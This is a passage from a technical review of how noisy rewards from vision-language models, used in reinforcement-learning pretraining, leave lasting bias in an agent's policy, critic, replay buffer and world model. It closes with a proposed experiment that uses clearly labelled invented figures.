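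With this method, ELLM was the only form of pretraining that led to some success on all seven final tasks. In a second environment, where a robot tidies a house, direct fine-tuning worked and ELLM usually matched or beat the alternatives. The language model recognised over 85% of the correct places for objects in two of the four scenes, but only 50% and 67% in the others. Pretraining worked much better in the first two scenes, as one would expect if the model's errors limit what the agent learns.

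### No task reward at the end

*LiFT* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) omits the second phase. A language model proposes tasks in Minecraft, and a VLM, MineCLIP, rewards the agent for matching the instruction. The policy is then tested without further training, so nothing corrects the VLM's errors.

LiFT has other safeguards. The agent starts from VPT, a policy that had already learned to play by imitation, and training penalises it for moving too far from VPT's behaviour. LiFT also averages the VLM's scores over several steps and rewards only new maximums.

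Over eight tasks, such as milking a cow or shearing a sheep, LiFT succeeded 50% of the time. VPT alone succeeded 19% of the time, and agents that sought novelty did slightly worse than VPT. LiFT succeeded 49% of the time when people, rather than the language model, wrote the training tasks, so the language model's occasional odd suggestions, such as "kill a plant", were not the main limit.

Success depended heavily on the safeguards. In shorter training runs, it fell from 42% to 33% without the smoothing and the new-maximum rule, and to zero when the agent didn't start from VPT. Nam and colleagues found that the VLM often gave high scores to behaviour that was only related to the task, rather than at the moment of success. On some tasks the agent got most of its reward for one part of the task and had trouble learning the rest. In LAMP or ELLM, a task reward could still have taught it the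 missing part. Nam and colleagues trained no agent on the true reward, so their results don't separate the policy bias from the difficulty of the tasks.

### Keeping the world model and discarding the policy

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) produced a real example of hovering. It used GPT-4 to pick the more interesting image from each of many pairs, then trained a small network on those choices to produce a reward. In one test, the agent had to find a key in a maze of rooms and use it to open a chest. With this reward alone, the agent fetched the key, went to the chest and stayed there without opening it. Standing at the chest with the key earned a high reward at every step, while opening the chest ended the episode.

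The full method adds Plan2Explore's disagreement bonus and gives it more weight when the agent is somewhere interesting. An agent at the chest then has a reason to try something new, and it completed the task far more often. LAMP gives novelty a fixed weight of 0.9 for the same purpose, regardless of where the agent is.

For the final task, Sancaktar and colleagues kept the world model and trained a new policy on the game's own sparse reward. Sekar and colleagues had done the same with Plan2Explore. A world model can be useful even if the policy that collected its data was biased. If the agent has opened the chest a few times, the world model can learn what opening it does, and the new policy can learn from this without inheriting the old policy's tendency to wait.

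On both tasks tested, agents with SENSEI's world model learned faster than agents that started from scratch. World models from Plan2Explore alone didn't help consistently. The comparison used ten runs per method and a sparse task reward, so it is stronger evidence than LAMP's that adding a VLM's judgements to novelty can help. But SENSEI also needed 500,000 earlier steps of Plan2Explore to collect the images for GPT-4, and both tasks come from simple dungeon games.

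Unlike all these studies, *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) compares keeping a flawed reward with dropping it, in simulated driving. Khanzada and Kwon trained a "teacher" on a dense reward for behavior such as staying in lane and making progress. A "student" then trained its own world model to match the teacher's, but learned its policy from scratch on a sparse reward for success, without copying the teacher's actions or value estimates.

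On unfamiliar routes, the student's success rate at following a lane was about 23% higher than the teacher's in relative terms. At overtaking, it was up to 27 times as high, which means the teacher succeeded less than 4% of the time on those routes. The students also did better than agents trained on the sparse reward without a teacher, so the world model had learned something useful from the dense reward.

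The dense reward came from the simulator's exact data rather than a VLM, so it had no scoring errors, and its only fault was that it measured the wrong quantity. The student also benefited from two rounds of training. Even so, the result supports the idea behind pretraining-only use. A reward that produces a poor policy can still help an agent learn how its environment works if a different reward trains the final policy.

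## What remains after the noisy reward is switched off

Switching off a noisy reward changes later learning but doesn't undo what the agent has already learned. Pham and colleagues make this point about their Atari bonus, which fades to zero during training. The earlier updates still affect the network, so it differs from the one that training without the bonus would have produced.

A VLM's error can survive in the world model, as well as in the policy, the critic and the replay buffer. Pretraining can also leave a neural network less able to learn anything new. Most experiments on these effects used correct rewards, so they show that early training can have a lasting influence, but not how much of a VLM's error would last.

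### A policy that rarely tries the right action

Suppose pretraining in the corridor taught the agent to walk left to X, the wrongly rewarded spot, and left it with a 5% chance of moving right at each step. The chance that it goes straight to the goal, ten moves right in a row, is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. An agent that flipped a coin at each step would do this about once in 1,000 attempts. If the task reward comes only at the goal, the pretrained agent practically never receives it, so fine-tuning has almost no successes to learn from.

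The designer can keep the policy more random during pretraining by stopping earlier or by rewarding randomness, as the actor-critic method SAC does. The designer can also mix random actions into fine-tuning. The table compares these remedies in the corridor.

| How the agent acts | Chance of ten straight moves to the goal |
|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, 5% chance of moving right | 1 in 10 trillion |
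| The same policy, with a coin flip on 20% of steps | 1 in 350 million |
| Pretrained policy kept at a 30% chance of moving right | 1 in 170,000 |
| Coin flips throughout one episode in ten | 1 in 10,000 |
| Coin flips throughout every episode | 1 in 1,000 |

Random steps scattered through an episode help little, because the pretrained policy takes the agent back towards X between them. Whole random episodes work far better, even though they make up only a tenth of all episodes. But a robot arm needs a better way to explore than moving randomly. Du and colleagues avoided the problem in Crafter by training a new policy and using the pretrained one only to suggest exploratory actions.

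Discarding the pretrained policy would remove its bias, but also much of the benefit of pretraining. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned simulated robots on kitchen tasks with and without the policy from an earlier training phase, and the robots did much better with it. That phase used the correct reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much a biased policy would help.

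### Old values in the critic

The critic has learned from the same false rewards. With b = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, it values staying at X at 0.1/0.05 = 2.0. After the switch, staying earns nothing, while walking from X to the goal is worth 0.569. The critic corrects its estimate slowly, because its target for staying at X includes that same estimate:

target = 0 + 0.95 × 2.0 = 1.9

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update moves the estimate a tenth of the way from 2.0 to 1.9, which gives 1.99. Each update multiplies the estimate by 0.995, so it takes about 251 updates to fall below 0.569, the value of leaving. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate starts at 10 and takes about 2,400 updates to fall below the value of leaving at that discount factor.

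These figures assume that the critic's estimate of the value of leaving X is already correct. In practice, pretraining has also raised the values of the squares around X, because an agent there could soon return to X, and those values have to fall too.

Using an existing estimate as part of the target is called bootstrapping. A critic can instead learn from full returns, the sums of the rewards that actually followed. An agent that stays at X for the rest of a long episode has a full return of 0, so each update multiplies the estimate by 0.9, and the estimate falls below 0.569 after only 12 updates.

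### Inherited values as shaped rewards

Wiewiora's theorem about potential-based shaping helps explain what inherited values do. It compares two simple learners that each keep a table of action values. One starts with values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaped reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of the task reward r. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only r. At each step, the shaped learner corrects its value in proportion to

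r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The other learner's values are higher by Φ(s) in state s and by Φ(s′) in state s′, so its correction is the same. If the two learners have the same experiences and the same learning rate, their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The learners therefore choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their choices depend only on the differences between action values.

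The theorem also applies in reverse. Starting fine-tuning with old state values has the same effect as giving a fresh learner potential-based rewards throughout fine-tuning. An inherited value of 2.0 at X acts like a potential of 2.0, which subtracts (1 − 0.95) × 2.0 = 0.1 from the agent's reward for every step it stays there, exactly the amount the false reward added. Like any potential, the inherited values can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

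This result covers only the part of the critic that is the same for every action in a state, but a pretrained critic may also rank the actions wrongly. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions as unrealistically strict, since two learners rarely see the same sequence of samples. The proof also doesn't account for how correcting the value of one state in a neural network shifts the values of others.

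Wiewiora also discusses how starting values affect the search for a goal. If they are lower than the best achievable values, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are higher and the environment is deterministic, it grows only polynomially, because each unrewarded visit lowers a state's value and makes the places the agent hasn't tried look better by comparison.

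In the corridor with b = 0.1, the inherited values are too high everywhere. Even one step from the goal, the critic's estimate is 1.20, although the agent can earn at most 1. The false positive should therefore eventually drive a simple learner away from X. An inherited false negative could last longer after the switch, because the agent has little reason to return to a state whose value is too low. This would be the opposite of what Huang and colleagues argued for training with the noisy reward still on.

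### When a wrong critic misleads the policy

How much the critic's errors affect the policy depends on how the agent estimates an action's advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced the estimate that PPO normally uses:

advantage = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

As in the basic actor-critic method, each δ is the critic's target for a step minus its earlier estimate. The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage estimate uses one reward and relies on the critic to estimate all later rewards. At λ = 1, the later critic values cancel, which leaves the full return minus the critic's value for the current state.

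The table applies both settings to the corridor's starting square. The inherited value is 1.9 in that square, 2.0 in the square to its left, and 1.805 in the square to its right.

| What the agent does | Advantage with λ = 0 | Advantage with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps right and walks on to the goal | 0.95 × 1.805 − 1.9 = −0.185 | 0.630 − 1.9 = −1.270 |
| Steps left and stays at X | 0.95 × 2.0 − 1.9 = 0 | 0 − 1.9 = −1.9 |

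With λ = 0, stepping left looks better, so the update reinforces the old mistake. With λ = 1, walking to the goal looks better by 0.630, which is the true difference. Both advantage estimates are negative at λ = 1 because the critic's value estimate is far too high, but the same 1.9 is subtracted from each return. This makes individual updates more variable without changing the update's direction when averaged over the policy's actions.

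Schulman and colleagues proved that a critic, however inaccurate, doesn't bias the policy update when λ is 1 and the update uses full returns. When λ is below 1, an inaccurate critic does bias the update, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Full returns therefore protect the policy from errors in an inherited critic, but they make learning noisier. They also don't solve the exploration problem, because the agent still has to reach the goal before any return can include the reward.

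The same reasoning applies to VLLR, where the VLM trains only the critic. If VLLR used λ = 1, the VLM's judgements could make the policy's updates less noisy but couldn't change their average direction. If λ is lower, the judgements can change that direction, so errors in them can bias the policy.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes a real case of a critic that started with the wrong values. Yuan, Yue and colleagues trained a language model to solve competition mathematics with long written reasoning. A rule-based program checked the answers, so the task reward was reliable. Following common practice, they initialised the critic from a reward model, which had learned to score only finished responses and gave unfinished ones low scores.

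The critic's values therefore tended to rise as a response got longer, whatever the model wrote. If they rise by 0.01 per token and λ is 0.95, this adds about 0.2 to the advantage of a token early in a long response, but only 0.045 to the advantage of a token five steps from the end. Training favoured the early tokens, the responses became much shorter, and accuracy fell.

Yuan and colleagues corrected the critic's starting values by holding the policy still and training the critic on full returns until its predictions were accurate. During later training, they kept λ = 1 for the critic and used a lower value for the policy. Together, the two changes raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. The second change also kept the reward from fading before it reached the early tokens, so the gain can't all be attributed to better starting values. Still, the experiment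 shows that a bad critic can ruin training even when every reward is correct.

### Keeping, resetting or warming up the critic

Replacing the pretrained critic with a fresh one removes the inherited values immediately. But if the agent keeps its old policy and the task reward is rare, the agent can keep staying at X as it learned to do in pretraining, because a critic that starts at zero gives δ = 0 for every unrewarded step.

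The old critic can help here. Suppose the agent has stayed at X long enough for the critic's value for X to fall to 1.5, while its value for the next square is still 2.0. Staying then gives δ = 0.95 × 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.075, and stepping away gives δ = 0.95 × 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.4. The update makes the agent more likely to leave, even though it has never received the task reward.

Zhou and colleagues trained agents on recorded data, using methods that deliberately assign low values to actions that are rare in the recordings. When the agents began to learn from their own experience alone, these low values spread through the critic, and on one kitchen task the success rate of two common methods dropped to nearly zero and never recovered. In response, Zhou and colleagues developed a warm-up, a short period for adjusting the critic before normal fine-tuning begins.

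WSRL keeps both the pretrained policy and the pretrained critic. It first runs the frozen policy for 5,000 steps to collect new data, then trains both on that data and whatever the agent collects afterwards. The agents still got worse at first, but they recovered quickly. Without the initial 5,000 steps, they did worse or their results varied much more.

On a real-robot peg insertion task, WSRL raised success from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A comparison method that started with the same recorded data but no pretrained agent failed all 20 attempts after 50 minutes.

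If an agent hovers beside a cup, 5,000 steps with the frozen policy would mostly be unrewarded hovering. The critic would learn that hovering earns nothing, but it would learn little about lifting. The warm-up data would also need some successes, for instance from demonstrations.

Other studies suggest that the pretrained critic may not be worth keeping. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same pretrained policy and either a pretrained critic or a random one. On six robot manipulation tasks, the pretrained critic made little difference, and on several it slowed learning. Any early advantage disappeared as training continued.

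Dong and colleagues attribute this to the critic having learned the value of the old policy's behaviour rather than the value of the better behaviour that fine-tuning produces. The mismatch occurred even when the old policy succeeded almost every time. If the reward was also wrong during pretraining, it adds a second source of error to the critic's estimates.

In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) skipped critic training in the first phase. They pretrained a policy by imitation, then added a new critic and warmed it up on the recorded data for 0.5% of the training steps. Across five groups of simulated tasks and four algorithms, this method generally matched or beat the usual approach. One algorithm improved most on a puzzle task, where its success rate rose from under 40% to about 70%.

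The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fresh critic, because in the usual approach the old critic had also helped train the policy. But in a separate test on a grid of 16 squares, where Li and colleagues deliberately gave the old critic wrong values, the fresh critic was more accurate throughout fine-tuning.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, kept the old critic and added a new one. They found that a randomly initialized critic could disrupt the policy early on, so they first trained the new critic on recorded data and new samples while keeping the policy frozen. The policy then learned from a weighted average of the two critics. This raised performance by an average of 30% on various simulated tasks. However, if the old critic had learned a VLM's errors during pretraining, the weighted average would still contain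 part of them.

All of these experiments used the correct task reward in both phases, and they don't settle whether a pretrained critic helps. Zhou and colleagues found that it sped up learning in mazes, where the recorded data covered many situations, but not in some other tasks. A noisy pretraining reward strengthens the case for a fresh critic. The designer then has to warm it up with the task reward, because data that still carries the VLM's scores would teach it the same errors.

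### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Even a fresh critic can learn a false value for X if the replay buffer still holds old rewards. Suppose half the stored steps at X carry the false reward of 0.1 and the other half, collected after the noisy reward was switched off, carry 0. The critic then learns an average reward of 0.05 per step and estimates the value of staying as 1.0, still above the 0.569 for leaving.

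Staying at X gets the lower estimated value only when fewer than 28% of the stored steps there carry the old reward. If the agent stayed there 100,000 times during pretraining, it would have to stay another 250,000 times to dilute the old rewards that far, assuming the buffer keeps everything. An agent that soon leaves X dilutes them even more slowly, so the critic can keep assigning a higher value to going back.

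The most direct remedy is to relabel the stored steps with the task reward. *PEBBLE* (2021) uses relabelling for agents that learn from a reward model trained on feedback, recalculating the reward for all past experience each time the model changes. This made learning more stable and considerably improved performance.

Relabelling is easy in a simulator, which can record whether the arm has lifted the cup. With a real robot, someone or something has to identify the successes in the stored images. If another VLM does this, its false positives enter the buffer in place of the old ones.

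Discarding the buffer removes every old reward but also loses information about how the environment responds to actions. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues found that periodically emptying the buffer badly hurt performance in agents whose networks they also reset. Their buffers held correct rewards, so keeping the old data had no comparable drawback. Bahrpeyma suggests emptying or reweighting the buffer when the shaped reward changes, but notes that this means reusing less past data. PPO avoids the problem because it discards its experience after each round of updates.

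### Replacing the reward predictor in a world model

A world model usually has one part that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward. The VLM's score doesn't affect how a cup moves when the gripper pushes it, so the designer can keep the state predictor and retrain the reward predictor on the task reward. Keeping the old reward predictor would be a serious mistake in an agent like LAMP's, which learns from imagined sequences, because the agent would go on training on predictions of the VLM's score after that score had been switched off.

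A new reward predictor needs examples of success. If the agent has never lifted the cup, the predictor learns to predict zero reward for every state, and imagined practice is no more informative than real practice. Relabelling the old experience can help if the agent succeeded during pretraining but the VLM did not detect it.

Correct movement predictions can still reflect the old reward in two ways. The model was trained mostly on the places where the pretrained agent spent its time, so it may predict hovering accurately and grasping badly. Its internal description of a scene may also leave out details that didn't matter for the old reward. This risk is greater in models such as MuZero, which Bahrpeyma describes as learning to predict the reward, value and policy without having to reconstruct the image.

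SENSEI succeeded with a retained world model, which suggests that these problems are manageable. But Sancaktar and colleagues also trained a new policy, so their experiment doesn't show whether replacing only the reward predictor would have been enough.

### Networks that learn badly after earlier training

Early training can damage later learning even when every reward is correct. Nikishin and colleagues showed this in an extreme experiment with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They collected 100 steps of experience, trained the agent on them with 100,000 updates, and then continued as normal, with one update per new step. After almost a million new steps, the agent still hadn't recovered. They call the tendency to overfit early experience "primacy bias".

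Another experiment tested whether such an agent learns poorly because it collects bad data. An agent that made nine updates per step learned poorly at the same running task. When a new network with the same settings was given that agent's replay buffer, it improved rapidly and came close to the best performance. The buffer therefore contained useful data, but the first network couldn't learn from it.

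One remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers regularly while keeping the replay buffer. This raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656 on a set of simulated movement tasks, and that of DrQ, which learns from images, from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but soon recovered. A designer could do one such reset when switching from pretraining to fine-tuning, if the buffer holds task rewards by then.

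Pretraining on one reward and fine-tuning on another resembles learning two tasks in sequence. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) studied such sequences with simulated robot arms in *Reset & Distill*. Trained from scratch, both SAC and PPO learned to push an object past a wall almost perfectly within 3 million steps. When they were first trained to sweep an object into a hole, both failed completely at the pushing task. This is negative transfer, in which earlier learning makes a later task harder than it would be for a new agent.

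The order and choice of tasks mattered. In 780 runs with pairs of tasks, PPO generally had more trouble than SAC, which had almost none on some pairs. Ahn and colleagues reset both the policy and the critic for every new task, and train a separate network to imitate the finished policies so that the old skills aren't lost. If a designer wants pretraining to speed up a new task, a full reset defeats the purpose unless the buffer or the world model carries over something useful.

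### Lost learning ability or old behaviour

A network's plasticity is its ability to learn from new data. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many proposed causes of plasticity loss, such as growing weights and units that stop responding. It defines plasticity loss as how much larger an older network's error is than a fresh network's after both train on a new task in the same way.

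An agent can do worse than a fresh one without having lost any plasticity (the general ability to learn) if its old behaviour keeps it from collecting useful data. Ahn and colleagues' results show how hard these causes are to separate. Their agents failed the second task but did much better on a third task, closing a window, which is difficult to explain if their networks had lost plasticity. Four methods designed to restore plasticity also left success on the second task far below what agents trained from scratch achieved.

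Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, developed a way to test for lost plasticity without changing the agent's current behaviour. They freeze the last layers of the network, h, and add two identical copies of a new set of layers, h₁ and h₂:

new output = h(x) + h₁(x) − h₂(x)

Only h₁ learns. It starts out identical to h₂, so the two cancel and the agent's predictions are the same immediately after the change. If the agent then starts to improve, the old layers had probably become hard to train. If it doesn't, something else is preventing improvement.

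On the Atari game Phoenix, the agent had stopped improving, and the injection doubled its final score. The agent had also stopped improving on Assault, but the injection made no difference there. At a score of around 2,800, Assault enters a stage that requires a previously useless action, and the agent didn't explore enough to discover that the action had become useful. A pretrained arm that hovers and never closes its gripper would have a similar problem. It would need better exploration, and resetting the last layers of its critic might not help.

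A designer can test whether the agent's network can still learn by adding successful demonstrations to the buffer. If the agent learns the task from them, the network still works, and the problem is probably that the policy wasn't producing successes. If the agent fails but a newly initialized agent succeeds with the same buffer, the old network is probably the cause.

### An experiment to measure carried-over bias

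Bahrpeyma recommends testing shaping methods with deliberately wrong rewards and judging the agents by an independent measure. Klein and colleagues describe a similar approach in image recognition, where experimenters train a network on altered data, for example with wrong labels, and then fine-tune it on clean data. The same approach could measure how much of a VLM's error remains after its reward is switched off.

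The experiment needs two groups of agents that differ only in their pretraining reward. A program reads the simulator's exact state and gives both groups a correct score for progress towards lifting a cup. For one group, it also adds a false positive of, say, 0.05 for every step the gripper is beside the cup without holding it. Both groups use the same novelty bonus and number of steps. All agents then fine-tune on the same success-only reward and treat the critic and buffer the same way.

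The carried-over bias is the difference in task return between the groups after fine-tuning. To show how much the switch helps, two more groups should keep receiving their pretraining score on top of the task reward. The success rates below are invented.

| Score during fine-tuning | Correct score | Score with the false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 80% | 72% |
| Left on | 82% | 30% |

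In this example, the false positive causes a loss of 52 percentage points if the score stays on and 8 points if the designer switches it off. Switching it off therefore removes about 85% of the bias.

The experimenters should check before the switch that agents in the second group hover more. If those agents never found the false reward, a small difference afterwards is not evidence about the switch's effect. The experimenters should also measure hovering after the switch, because an arm may pause beside the cup and still lift it in time. Testing at several points during fine-tuning would show whether the gap has stopped shrinking or is still closing, which would suggest slow learning.

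Even a real gap could arise simply because the second group receives more reward in total. To test this, another control group could receive the same extra amount spread evenly over all steps of a fixed-length episode, so that no behaviour earns more of it than another.

To find out where the bias persists, the experimenters can change one part of the biased agents at the switch:

- **Policy:** replace it with the policy from an agent pretrained on the correct score.
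- **Critic:** do the same with the critic, or start a fresh one and warm it up on task rewards.
- **Replay buffer:** relabel the stored steps with the task reward.
- **World model:** keep the movement predictions and train a new reward predictor.
- **Network:** inject new layers without changing the predictions.

If one of these changes closes most of the gap, the part it changed was probably responsible. Exchanging parts can itself lower performance, because a critic from one agent doesn't match another agent's policy. The experimenters should therefore make the same exchanges between agents that were all trained with the correct score, and subtract any resulting drop.

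Such an experiment needs more runs than is usual in this field. If success rates vary by about 10 points from run to run, detecting an 8-point difference 80% of the time takes about 25 runs per group. With three runs per method, as in LAMP, the uncertainty would be as large as the difference. Repeating the experiment with a dense task reward would show how much LAMP's results depend on the guidance its agents received during fine-tuning.
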